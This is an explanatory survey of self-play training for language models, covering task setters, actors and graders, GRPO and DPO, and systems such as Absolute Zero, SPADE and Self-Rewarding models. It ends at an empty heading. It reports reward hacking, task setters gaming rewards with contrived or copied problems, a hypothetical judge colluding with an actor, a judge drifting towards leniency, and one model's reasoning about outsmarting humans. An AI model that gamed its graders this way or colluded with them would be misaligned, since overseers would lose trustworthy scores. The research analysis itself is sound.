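# Separating the Roles of Task Setter, Actor and Grader in AI Training

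## The three roles and the ways they can be shared

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores for its own output, after earlier stages in which the model learns to imitate existing text. The training adjusts the model to produce output that scores higher. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve models at mathematics, programming and long tasks with software tools, and to make everyday answers more helpful.

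In AI training, a task setter produces problems, an actor attempts them, and a grader scores the attempts. (Papers also call the task setter a proposer or challenger, the actor a solver or policy, and the grader a verifier or judge.) The actor is always a model in training. The task setter and grader used to be people, or files and programs that people had written. Language models now do much of both jobs, and often the model is the actor itself or a copy of it. Training in which a model improves using tasks or opponents produced by itself or its copies is called self-play.

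A grader that has a lot in common with the actor may miss the actor's mistakes. How serious this problem is depends on what they have in common.

### One training step

Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the example of adding up all the prime numbers less than 20, which gives 77. The actor attempts the question several times, and the attempts differ because it picks its words partly at random. Suppose four attempts end in 77, 78, 78 and 60. (The 78s counted 1 as a prime, and the 60 left out 17.) The grader here is a few lines of code that extract the final number and compare it with 77, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that text like the first attempt becomes a little more likely and text like the other three a little less.

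Self-play systems commonly make that adjustment with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

In the example the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. A cap limits how much one update can change the model, and a penalty usually discourages it from drifting too far from an earlier version. The older standard algorithm needed an extra network to predict the expected score, but GRPO uses the group average instead.

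If all four attempts had been right, or all four wrong, every score would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from the question. A task setter therefore needs to produce tasks that the actor solves only some of the time. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares the formulas that several systems use to reward a task setter. In R-Zero, a self-play system from 2025, the reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, less a penalty for repetitive questions. Here p is the solve rate, the share of the actor's attempts that succeed. Before the penalty, the reward is 1 for a question the actor solves half the time, 0.5 for one it solves a quarter of the time, and 0 for one it always or never solves.

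The other common algorithm, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, doesn't use reinforcement learning. It needs only pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. From the four attempts above, a developer might pair the 77 with one of the 78s. DPO then raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, measuring both against a reference copy of the model. It adjusts most strongly on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO doesn't need numerical scores, but it still needs a grader to decide which answer in each pair is better.

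### Kinds of grader

An outside check is a test of correctness that does not depend on any model's opinion. Examples include the comparison with 77, compilers, proof checkers, and unit tests, which run a program on inputs with known results. Lambert's coding example asks for a function that returns Fibonacci numbers and tests it on the inputs 0, 1 and 10. Outside checks are not infallible, since a wrong program could in principle pass these three tests, but a confident explanation of the program has no effect on the result.

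An LLM judge is a language model in the grader's role. When the judge is given a reference answer, it mostly checks whether the two answers match. Yu, Liang and their co-authors used OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare final answers with the known ones on mathematics benchmarks. In SPICE, a system described in *Learning What to Practice* (2026), a model generates both the questions and the reference answers from documents it did not write.

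A reference-free judge sees only the question and the answer, and has to work out for itself what a good answer would look like. Essays, advice and open-ended research tend to get this kind of judge because they mostly have no answer key. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, tested nine models as judges on 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone could mislead a grader. The judges' average accuracy in picking the better answer ranged from 36% to 54%, which is roughly chance. With a rubric, a list of criteria to score against, the averages rose to between 64% and 84%. Such misleading cases are not typical of what a judge grades, but reinforcement learning tends to steer an actor towards them because they earn high reward.

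Majority voting needs neither a judge nor an answer key. The training software treats the actor's most common answer as correct. In the example above, that answer is 78, which is wrong, so the update makes the one correct attempt less likely. A self-consistency reward like this can only help where the actor's most common answer is usually right, and performance in training loops that rely on it has tended to peak early and then decline.

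*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compares two settings that differ only in the grader. It uses puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In the basic setting, one model both generates and verifies the solutions. In the "oracle" setting, an exact match against the stored solution replaces the model's verification.

### What two roles can share

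Weights are the most visible thing that roles can share. One set of weights can fill two roles if the software gives the model different instructions for each. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a single model writes small training environments as computer programs and then tries to solve them. An update for either role changes both. Alternatively, the two roles can use copies that start out identical and then train separately, or one copy can be frozen, so that it stays fixed while the other trains.

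Roles can also share a training signal, meaning that the same event raises both rewards. SPADE (Liu et al.) points out that a task setter rewarded for the actor's failures can write unsolvable environments, while one rewarded for the actor's successes can inflate the scores without teaching the actor anything. SPADE bases the task setter's reward partly on the gap between the actor's score with a hint and its score without one, which is near zero for both impossible and trivial tasks.

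The roles can also share conversation context, or more broadly, the information they see. A judge that reads the actor's reasoning before working out its own answer may repeat the actor's mistake. Giving the judge documents the actor lacked may let it catch an error the actor could not have caught.

Two models with different weights may still come from the same developer or model family, and if so, they probably learned from similar text by similar methods. One of the SPADE comparisons used models from different developers and families. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote the environments, and a Qwen model from Alibaba trained on them.

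The last item is write access to the test. In SPADE, the task setter writes the reward function along with the rest of the environment. Code does the scoring, which is a kind of outside check, but a model decided what counts as success.

These things vary independently, as a few systems side by side make clear:

| System | Task setter and actor | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | one set of weights | code execution |
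| Self-Questioning Language Models | one set of weights | majority vote |
| R-Zero | two copies of one base model | majority vote |
| SPADE | one set of weights | code that the task setter wrote |

So calling a pipeline's roles "separate" is rather uninformative. For example, in *SCOPE* (2026), a self-play system for open-ended tasks about documents, the task setter, actor and grader all start as the same base model. The task setter and actor then train, while the grader stays frozen. The grader is separate in the sense that training cannot make it more lenient. But it has exactly the knowledge that the actor started with, so it will probably share the base model's systematic errors. The roles are also partly separate in the information they have, because the grader writes its rubrics directly from the source document, whereas the actor has to search for the relevant passages.

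The SCOPE grader also serves as a data gate, which filters the self-made tasks before they enter training. Without the gate, the task setter drifted into producing generic tasks unrelated to the document because they still earned the reward, which shows that task setters can game a reward just as actors can.

A system called DARC makes the opposite choice. According to *Learning What to Practice*, its teacher has the same weights as its student but also sees the source documents, so the two roles differ only in the information they have.

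### Why developers merge the roles

The simplest reason is cost. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI label costs less than a cent. Training environments are even more expensive. Liu and colleagues report in the SPADE paper that major laboratories have considered spending more than $1 billion a year on them.

AI feedback is cheap, but Lambert's rule of thumb is that it has low noise and high bias, while human data has high noise and low bias. Averaging over many labels reduces noise but not bias, so a model that trains on a biased grader for long enough will learn the bias.

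Human-written tasks are also scarce, which is a separate problem from their price. An actor exhausts any fixed pool of tasks, since GRPO gives no signal on questions that the actor always solves, and people can only write new ones so fast. Self-made tasks seem to help. In the experiments of Yu, Liang and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 49.9 across nine benchmarks before R-Zero's self-play and 53.7 after it, with no human examples. Mixing in 5% of a human-derived dataset of 232,000 questions raised the average to 56.7, slightly above the 56.0 of a model trained on the whole dataset.

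*J-Zero* (2026) argues that a frozen grader limits how far the actor can improve, because once the actor does well on every distinction the grader can make, further training has no signal to use. The remedy is to let the grader improve too. For a developer without access to a stronger model, the improving actor is the natural source of a better grader.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that a model may be able to grade work at the limit of its own ability because setting and checking a task is often much easier than solving it. Their extreme case is the one-way function of cryptography, which is quick to compute and very slow to reverse. Multiplication is a familiar candidate. A task setter can pick two large primes, multiply them, and ask for the factors. It already knows the answer because it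 chose the primes, and it can check any attempt with one multiplication.

This is a good argument for factoring, but it is weaker in some domains than in others. The same paper describes the gap as large in mathematics, minimal in grammar correction, and possibly reversed in healthcare, where judging the advice may be harder than giving it. A grader also doesn't automatically improve when the actor does. Most systems train the grader on self-consistency or on the model's own confidence, and Liu, Qi and their co-authors point out that neither guarantees a better grader. Some systems need to give the grader known correct answers periodically to keep it accurate.

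### Where the two ideas came from

Self-play with a task setter is older than today's language models. Sukhbaatar and colleagues developed an asymmetric version in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017), with two agents, Alice and Bob. A later robotics paper, *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (2024), describes the procedure. Alice starts in some state and takes a series of actions, and her final state becomes Bob's goal. The environment then resets, and Bob tries to reach that goal from the same starting state. Bob earns a reward if he succeeds, and Alice earns one if he fails, sometimes with a penalty for setting undesirable goals.

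This setup guaranteed that every goal was reachable, because Alice had just reached it, and that Bob's success could be checked directly in the environment. When a language model makes up an exam question, there is no guarantee that the question can be answered or that an answer can be checked in this way.

Before AI feedback, developers paid people to compare pairs of answers and trained models on the results. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model make the comparisons, guided by a list of principles they had written, called the constitution. First, a model used the principles to criticise and revise its own answers, and the revised answers became training data. Then a model used principles from the list to choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and these choices replaced human labels. The grader was a reference-free judge that applied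 standards written by people. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) later had the model in training grade its own answers.

### Three different failures

A grader may accept bad work for at least three reasons. The prime-number question can illustrate all three if an LLM judge with no answer key replaces the code that compares answers with 77.

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. For example, if the judge gives higher scores to long, confident derivations, the actor learns to add two pages of confident derivation to its answer of 78.

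A shared blind spot is an error that the actor makes and one or more graders fail to notice. Here the actor and the judge both count 1 as a prime, so the judge adds up the numbers carefully, gets 78, and accepts the answer.

Collusion means that agents approve each other's work without the required check because doing so earns both a reward. In this version the judge could have found the mistake, but it earns a reward whenever an answer passes, so it approves the 78 without adding anything up.

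The three failures produce the same score but need different remedies. A judge that ignores length would stop this particular reward hacking but would not fix the blind spot, which exists before the first update and needs no incentive. Collusion requires a grader that can catch the error but has a reason not to, so changing the rewards could end it even if the models stayed the same.

The failures can overlap. If a judge misses one kind of error, training may push the actor to exploit that blind spot by making more errors of that kind. Other cases are pure reward hacking. Lambert mentions models that repeat rare fragments of text because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores.

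## Setting and solving one's own problems with an outside checker

The most direct way to avoid a lenient or mistaken grader is to have a program grade the attempts instead of a model. A model can still set its own tasks and attempt them. This works best in programming and formal mathematics, where programs that check answers already exist. These checks mostly settle whether an answer is correct, but not whether the task was worth solving, and task setters in these systems have repeatedly drifted towards tasks that weren't.

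### How Absolute Zero works

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a language model without any human-written problems or answers. Each task comes from a triplet: a short Python program, an input, and the output that the program returns for that input. The actor sees part of the triplet and has to work out the rest. One round goes like this:

1. The model, as task setter, reads a few of its own earlier tasks and writes a new program and input. Its instructions ask for something different from the examples.
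2. A code executor runs the program on the input. It rejects the task if the program crashes, returns nothing, uses a package from a list of risky ones, or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise it stores the output as the correct answer.
3. The same model, now as actor, attempts the task several times.
4. The executor checks each attempt, and the results determine the rewards for both roles.
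5. A single update adjusts the weights that the two roles share.

The actor gets three types of task. Suppose a program doubles every number in a list and adds up the results, so that the input [1, 2, 3] gives 12. In a deduction task, the actor gets the program and the input and has to predict the output. In an abduction task, it gets the program and the output and has to find an input that produces 12. The list [6] would also be correct, because the executor runs the program on the actor's input and checks whether the output matches. In an induction task, the actor gets some input–output pairs and a short description, and has to write the program. The executor then tests that program on pairs the actor hasn't seen.

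Zhao and colleagues gave the model only one example, a trivial program that returns its input, and they think the model could have managed without it.

The roles stay separate mainly because the task setter never declares the answer. It writes the program, but Python determines what the program returns. By contrast, SPADE's task setter also writes the reward function.

An executor shows almost infallibly what a program does with a given input, but a wrong program can still pass its unit tests. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) therefore uses formal verification in self-play for code generation. A formal verifier tries to prove that a program meets a written specification on every allowed input, so a wrong program can't pass just because the tests missed the inputs on which it fails. The specification itself could still be poor.

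### The reward for hard tasks

The actor earns 1 for a correct answer. The task setter's reward depends on the solve rate, s:

setter's reward = 1 − s if s is strictly between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

Tasks that fail the executor's checks incur a penalty. For valid tasks with eight attempts each, the formula gives the following rewards, shown next to those from R-Zero's formula (without its penalty for repetition):

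| Attempts solved | Solve rate | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues' formula gives the task setter the highest reward for tasks that the actor solves only rarely, although they describe it as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty. A task that the actor solves once in eight attempts earns 75% more than one it solves half the time. If the actor always fails, the reward drops to zero.

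This training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model's average across coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparison model, which had trained on 57,000 human-curated examples, averaged 48.6. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though every training task was about code. Some models that had trained directly on mathematics still did better there, with averages as high as 45.8.

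Gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. A weaker Llama model gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from human-curated mathematics problems. So the method seems to depend on a fairly capable base model, which makes sense if that model has to write the curriculum.

The Llama model also produced some worrying text. In one chain of thought, it wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", which Zhao and colleagues call an "uh-oh moment". They list safety as a limitation of their work and conclude that the method still needs oversight, even though people don't have to write the tasks. A few odd passages are weak evidence of what a model would do, but the executor would not have caught worse ones, because it checks only the final answer, not the reasoning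 behind it.

### How a task setter games an honest check

*Survive or Collapse* (2026) studies how filters and rewards affect the stability of such loops. The actor's objective is to complete tasks, and the task setter's is to make them difficult for the current actor. The solve rate is an easily computed measure of difficulty, but it doesn't distinguish between the reasons for failure.

The simplest way to exploit this is to set an unsolvable task, as the SPADE paper warned. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) addresses this by first checking that each problem is valid and counting the actor's failures only on problems that pass. Absolute Zero has a similar defence, because the executor computes the answer and a task that nobody solves earns no reward.

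*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trains models to answer questions with a search engine. The task setter starts from a stored answer, such as a person's name, searches for documents about it, and writes a question with that answer. The task setter's reward is 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate. There is no exception for s = 0, so an impossible question would earn the maximum. To prevent this, a model first tries to answer the question from the documents that the task setter found, without searching, and the system drops the question if the model fails.

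However, a task setter that has read five biographies can ask, "Who is the earliest-born individual?" That is easy with the five biographies to hand and hopeless without them. Lu and colleagues made the trick harder by mixing four unrelated documents into the check. The average score on questions that need several steps rose from 38.2 to 41.6. With seven unrelated documents it fell to 35.9, apparently because the check became too confusing. (An LLM judge decides whether answers match the stored ones, so this is a less pure outside check than a code executor.)

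A task can be useless even if it is valid, its answer is right and the actor sometimes finds it. For example, the actor might fail seven times out of eight on a program that makes forty fiddly changes to a string. The setter would earn 0.875 for that task, but the actor would learn little from it. An outside check on the answer would not detect this problem.

### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, showed this happening in formal mathematics. They used Lean, a language for writing theorems and proofs whose compiler accepts a proof only if every step is valid. They started with 5,000 theorems and removed those that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini judged impossible to prove because of errors in translating them into Lean, which left 3,323. The goal was to prove as many of these as possible in a very long training run.

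Their system, Self-Guided Self-Play, has three roles, all starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The actor and task setter train separately. The third role, the Guide, is a frozen copy that scores the self-made problems. (It had some brief extra training beforehand, because the original model got the output format right only 55% of the time.)

In each round, the task setter sees every theorem that the actor hasn't yet solved and writes a simpler, related one for each. The actor makes eight attempts at each theorem, old and new, and Lean checks the proofs. The Guide scores each new theorem on how relevant it is to its target and how cleanly it is stated. The task setter's reward is a product:

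setter's reward = difficulty × Guide score

Difficulty is 1 − s, as in Absolute Zero, except that it is zero for problems that were never solved and for the easiest 30% of the batch. Because the two parts are multiplied, a problem gets almost no reward if it is hard but has a Guide score near zero, or if it is elegant but too easy.

Bailey and colleagues then removed the Guide and changed nothing else. After about 4 million proof attempts, the task setter began to produce far more problems whose solve rates suggested the actor could learn from them. Most were contrived. Over 80% had conclusions that joined several claims with "or", compared with less than 10% of the original theorems, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the usual length. A statement joined by "or" is true if any one of its parts is true. Presumably the actor could prove it once it found the right part, but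 failed often enough before then to make the problem look hard. Lean checked every proof correctly.

To compare the variants, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of the 3,323 theorems solved at least once and estimated where it would level off. The estimate was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. Refitting the curve on random halves of the data moved the estimates by about 1.1 points, so the 1.6-point gap is believable but not large. The version with the Guide was also ahead throughout training, which is better evidence than the fitted curve.

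It is a little surprising that such a severe collapse did so little harm. One reason may be that it came late. Another is that the task setter was still shown the unsolved theorems, even without the Guide. When the researchers removed those theorems as well, self-play did no better than plain reinforcement learning on the original theorems, whereas the variant that lacked only the Guide clearly beat it. So showing the task setter what the actor needed to solve made more difference than having the Guide judge the results.

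The full system's ceiling was 7% higher than that of plain reinforcement learning. After 6.3 million attempts, it had also solved more theorems than a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did with four attempts at each theorem. That comparison favors the small model, which had trained on those same theorems for about 200 rounds. The results on the 1,346 theorems that plain reinforcement learning never solved in 4 million attempts are more telling. Self-play solved almost 10% of them, although it took 8 million attempts.

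The actor can also stall the loop. With a different training algorithm, the actor's proofs of any given theorem became nearly identical, so it solved each problem either every time or never. The task setter received no reward in either case and stopped learning, and the performance ceiling was essentially the same as without self-play. The algorithm that worked trained the actor only on correct proofs of problems that the actor solved at most half the time.

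The Guide is an LLM judge made from the same base model as the roles it supervises, so it brings a model's opinion back into a system that was supposed to do without one. But it judges only the problems, so a bad Guide can waste the actor's time but can't make a false proof pass. It also depends on people more than the name "self-guided" suggests. After a long test run, Bailey and colleagues identified what was wrong with the resulting problems and rewrote the Guide's instructions until it marked such problems down. They expect that the hardest theorems will need a Guide that learns, since what counts as a useful stepping stone will change as the actor improves.

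### Why not freeze the task setter?

A task setter that never trains can't learn to game its reward. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used a fixed model to write problems. With a fixed setter, however, the actor soon runs out of things to learn.

Bailey and colleagues also tested a frozen task setter. The number of useful new problems fell steadily as the actor mastered everything that the task setter tended to write. The system still did better than plain reinforcement learning, but worse than both versions in which the task setter saw the targets and kept learning. One of those versions had no Guide, and its task setter cheated, which the frozen one did not.

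Lu and colleagues found the same problem in Search Self-play. When only the actor trained, its reward quickly climbed to around 0.9, and its scores on two held-out benchmarks rose and then fell. The actor ended with an average of 44.2 across seven benchmarks, up from 41.5 before training. When both roles trained, the average was 49.5. In that case, the actor's reward rose early and then dipped because the questions were getting harder.

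Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play*, froze the task setter in experiments with six small Qwen models, and all six averaged lower in mathematics. The losses ranged from about 1 point to 4.4 points, with the largest model falling from 51.2 to 46.8. They also found that two separate models scored higher than one model in both roles (38.3 against 35.1), though they tested this at only one model size.

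Dual-Play, by contrast, has no outside checker. The task setter reads a passage of mathematical text and writes both a question and its answer, and the actor earns a reward for agreeing with that answer. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to estimate how often the setter's answers were right. For questions where the actor agreed with the setter at most 20% of the time, the estimate was only 31%. The system discards these questions and those where the actor always agrees. About 73% of the remaining questions have correct answers.

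Without an outside checker, the system has to throw away hard questions to avoid bad ones. In Absolute Zero, a low solve rate at least means the actor found the task difficult.

Some evidence, though, suggests that rewarding the task setter helps only a little. When Zhao and colleagues stopped rewarding the task setter in Absolute Zero and trained only the actor, the average fell by just 1.4 points, from 46.8 to 45.4. *CompassPlay* (2026) reports a later replication of that setup on a different Qwen model. In mathematics, a single run with an unrewarded task setter scored 48.0, while three runs with Absolute Zero's reward averaged 47.7. The reward did help on coding, where the score was 56.9 with it and 55.0 without it.

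These results conflict less than they seem to. In Absolute Zero the two roles share weights, so the task setter keeps changing with the actor even without its own reward, and it may well write harder programs as the model gets better at code. It seems important that the tasks keep changing, but it is much less clear whether rewarding difficulty is the best way to change them.

### Rewarding tasks for what they teach

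Two papers from late 2026 try to reward something closer to the value of a task. Measuring that value directly, by training a copy of the actor on the task and seeing whether it improves, takes a great deal of compute. CompassPlay's reimplementation of an existing system that does this for groups of tasks took 109 GPU-hours for 20 training steps, while its own method took 95 GPU-hours for 200 steps.

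CompassPlay estimates the improvement without doing the training. For any task with a known solution, one can calculate a gradient, which describes how the actor's error on that solution changes with each of its weights. A training step moves the weights against the gradient. Call the gradient for the new task g and the gradient for a set of reference solutions r. If the actor takes a small step of size η on the new task, its error on the reference solutions falls by approximately η(g · r), where g · r is the dot product of the two gradients. Tasks with large gradients would score well on this measure whatever they taught, so CompassPlay divides by the lengths:

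setter's reward = (g · r) ÷ (|g| |r|)

This is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. It is 1 if training on the task would move the weights in the same direction as training on the references, 0 if the two directions are unrelated, and negative if the task would make the actor worse on the references. Two tasks that the actor solves half the time would both get a reward of 0.5 in Absolute Zero, but their rewards here can be very different. The solve rate is still used to exclude tasks that the actor always or never solves.

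In the coding experiments, the references were solutions to 32 mathematics problems, which the task setter never saw. The new reward raised the average by 1.5 points in coding and 2.65 in mathematics compared with Absolute Zero's reward. The mathematics result is noisy, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points across the three runs. The new reward also takes more computing. When both methods are limited to 69 GPU-hours, its advantage shrinks to about 1 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics.

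The researchers then tried the method on the 3,323 Lean theorems. This time the task setter saw a theorem that the actor had already proved, and the actor's proof was the reference. The task setter learned to write the same theorem again, because that was the easiest way to write a problem that trained the actor in the same direction as the original. By round 75, 96% of its eligible problems were near-copies of the theorem it had seen. In the rounds the researchers audited, 77.5% were the same theorem with only the names changed. Under the plain difficulty reward, near-copies had fallen below 1%.

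Multiplying the reward by a novelty score, which is higher when the two statements share fewer words, brought the copying rate below 0.5%. Training with the corrected reward took 40% fewer GPU-hours to reach the number of theorems solved with the difficulty reward by round 150. At round 150 the totals were close, at 2,031 theorems with the corrected reward and 2,010 with the difficulty reward, and each reward was tested in a single run.

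*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that take many steps, such as finding and moving objects in a simulated house or using several phone apps together. It's hard to write good tasks for such an environment without first finding out what is possible, so the task setter explores, announces a task, and then does it. It can mark subtasks along the way, and the software saves the state of the environment at each one and at the end. The actor starts from the same point with only the written description. The task setter shows that the goal is reachable by reaching it first, as Alice did in the asymmetric self-play of 2017.

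The saved states also make partial credit possible without a judge. An attempt that reaches the final state scores 1, and any other attempt scores the share of subtasks it completed. Suppose the actor fails a four-subtask task four times, completing 0, 1, 1 and 3 subtasks. Pass-or-fail scoring would give all four attempts 0, leaving GRPO no differences to learn from. With partial credit, the scores are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, so training can favour the attempt that got furthest.

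Explorer-Zero keeps the difficulty reward, so its task setter still earns the most for tasks that the actor solves half the time. It also earns bonuses for marking subtasks and using a variety of actions. A bonus for every subtask could encourage the task setter to add unnecessary steps, but the software gives no credit for duplicates. Liu, Belli and their co-authors also checked for irrelevant steps and found that a larger share of the task setter's actions contributed to the final task when it earned the bonus than when it didn't.

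On AppWorld, the benchmark with phone apps, a 30-billion-parameter model completed 59.7% of tasks after self-play, up from 25.2%. Reinforcement learning on human-written tasks reached 62.7%. Self-play followed by human-written tasks reached 69.2%, though with more training in total. The gap was wider in the simulated house, where self-play reached 85.1% and training on human-written tasks reached 95.7%.

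Much of the benefit came from having the task setter act in the environment. A version that wrote tasks without exploring, and took the actor's most common final state as correct, scored 29.5% on AppWorld. Exploration raised this to 45.8%, and subtasks accounted for the rest of the gain. Since subtasks changed both the tasks and the actor's rewards, the experiment can't show which change mattered more.

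### Correct answers to the wrong questions

An outside checker limits the damage that a bad task setter can do. The actor may still waste effort, but that is much less harmful than learning wrong answers. When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, the actor spent much of its time on silly theorems, but every proof it learned from was valid and it still beat plain reinforcement learning. In Dual-Play, by contrast, roughly a quarter of the questions that survived the filter trained the actor to give a wrong answer.

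But the checker does not measure whether a correct answer is worth having. In the systems that improved on the plain difficulty reward, that judgment came largely from people, who supplied theorems they wanted proved, instructions they had revised by hand, 32 solved mathematics problems, or an environment they had built. Even then, a task setter could score well on the new measure without doing what its designers wanted, as the copied theorems show. Worth can also mean more than usefulness for training. Liu, Belli and their co-authors point out that their checks measure whether the actor completed a task, not whether the task was safe or appropriate.

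## Training a model on its own grades

When a task has no outside check, people or a model must grade the answers, and the cheapest model to use is the one being trained. A model can learn something from its own grades, but mostly it learns to give the answers it already favours more reliably. When the grade depends only on how well the model's answers agree or how confident it is in them, long training has usually ended in collapse.

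### The self-rewarding loop

The usual grader, a reward model trained on human preferences, stays frozen while the actor trains. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) wanted a grader that would improve along with the actor, so they used Meta's Llama 2 70B as both.

They first trained the model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. A model had written the grades in those examples, and the researchers kept only the ones that ranked the answers as human raters had. Each round of self-training then had five steps:

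1. A fixed chat version of Llama 2 writes new prompts in the style of existing ones.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer out of 5, three times, and the software averages the scores. A written rubric awards one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair, unless their scores are equal.
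5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the updated model starts the next round.

The paper counts three rounds, but the first used only the human-derived examples. The other two show the effect of the model's own grades:

| Version | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Answer length (first version = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1 |
| Second | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1.4 |
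| Third | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2.3 |

So the model got better at judging as well as answering, even though the loop added no new examples of grading. But self-training raised its agreement with people by only 3 percentage points, whereas the original grading examples had raised it by almost 14. The wording of the rubric mattered even more. Before any training on grading, the model agreed with people 65.1% of the time using the point-by-point rubric and 26.6% using one that described five levels of quality.

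The longer answers make the win rates harder to interpret, because GPT-4 decided the winners and model judges tend to favour longer answers. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and their preferences followed the same trend. Self-preference matters less here because the loop only compares the model's answers with each other.

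Mathematics and reasoning improved little, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two self-graded rounds. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and expected the gains to level off.

### Grading the grades

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) argues that this loop does too little to improve the judge, so the actor will soon stop improving or learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. It proposes a third role, the meta-judge, which the same model also fills.

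In this version, Llama 3 8B writes seven answers to each prompt and grades each one 11 times. The software picks the answer whose grades vary most. The meta-judge then compares pairs of judgments of that answer and decides which applied the rubric more accurately. DPO trains the model on preference pairs made from the best and worst judgments, as well as pairs made from the best and worst answers. To stop answers from getting longer, the software chooses the shortest of the high-scoring answers as the preferred answer and the longest of the low-scoring answers as the rejected one.

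After four rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same loop without judge training reached 35.5%, so judge training added about 4 points. Using a separate grader gave a worse result than self-grading after one round. The win rate was 24.6% when a 34-billion-parameter reward model chose the answer pairs, compared with 27.9% when the model graded its own answers. The reward model's bias toward long answers may explain the difference.

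However, the meta-judge got worse. It preferred the judgment with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. This made the judge more generous, and its average score for a fixed model's answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, although the answers were no better. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two of the four rounds. Adding the meta-judge as a third role brought in no new evidence about which answers were good, so nothing in the loop could correct the drift.

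### Why a model can learn from its own opinion

One reason a model can learn from its own grades is that checking an answer is sometimes easier than producing one, as with factoring. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The player has to search for a combination that works but can check one with a line of arithmetic.

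Small Qwen models graded their own solutions. After about 200 training steps, the grades became less accurate as the actor began to exploit the grader. Their accuracy later partly recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. A version already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% correct to more than 80%. The base version succeeded with only one of the two grading prompts tried, so even an easy check depends on the model understanding the request.

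Voting can also give a model better answers than it usually produces. Suppose an actor gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% over many different mistakes. A single attempt will probably be wrong, but the most common answer in 32 attempts will almost always be right. If training rewards agreement with that answer, the actor learns to give on its first attempt the answer it previously needed voting to find.

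Researchers call this sharpening, because training concentrates probability on answers that the model already favours. He and colleagues worked out the process for majority voting. Let p be the probability that the actor gives the majority answer, and let β be the strength of the penalty for drifting from the previous version. If each round of training fully optimised the reward, the result would be:

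new p = p × e^(1/β) ÷ (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, a probability of 40% would rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Each real update makes only part of this change. But He and colleagues prove that the probability approaches 100% as long as the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely. The formula doesn't include correctness, so in the prime-number example the actor's probability of answering 78 would approach 100%.

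He and colleagues then trained a model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, using a related reward for confidence. The model's main answer switched between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, the model became surer of its original answer.

Training on one problem can help with another, even when the model is mostly reinforcing wrong answers. The researchers picked six problems where this was happening and trained the model on each separately. Each time, it learned to solve the same two other problems, which it had previously got wrong. These two were favourable cases, because the model's most confident attempts at them were usually right when it trained on them directly. It already leaned towards the right answers, so becoming more decisive in general was enough for it to solve them.

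### What the 2026 proof covers

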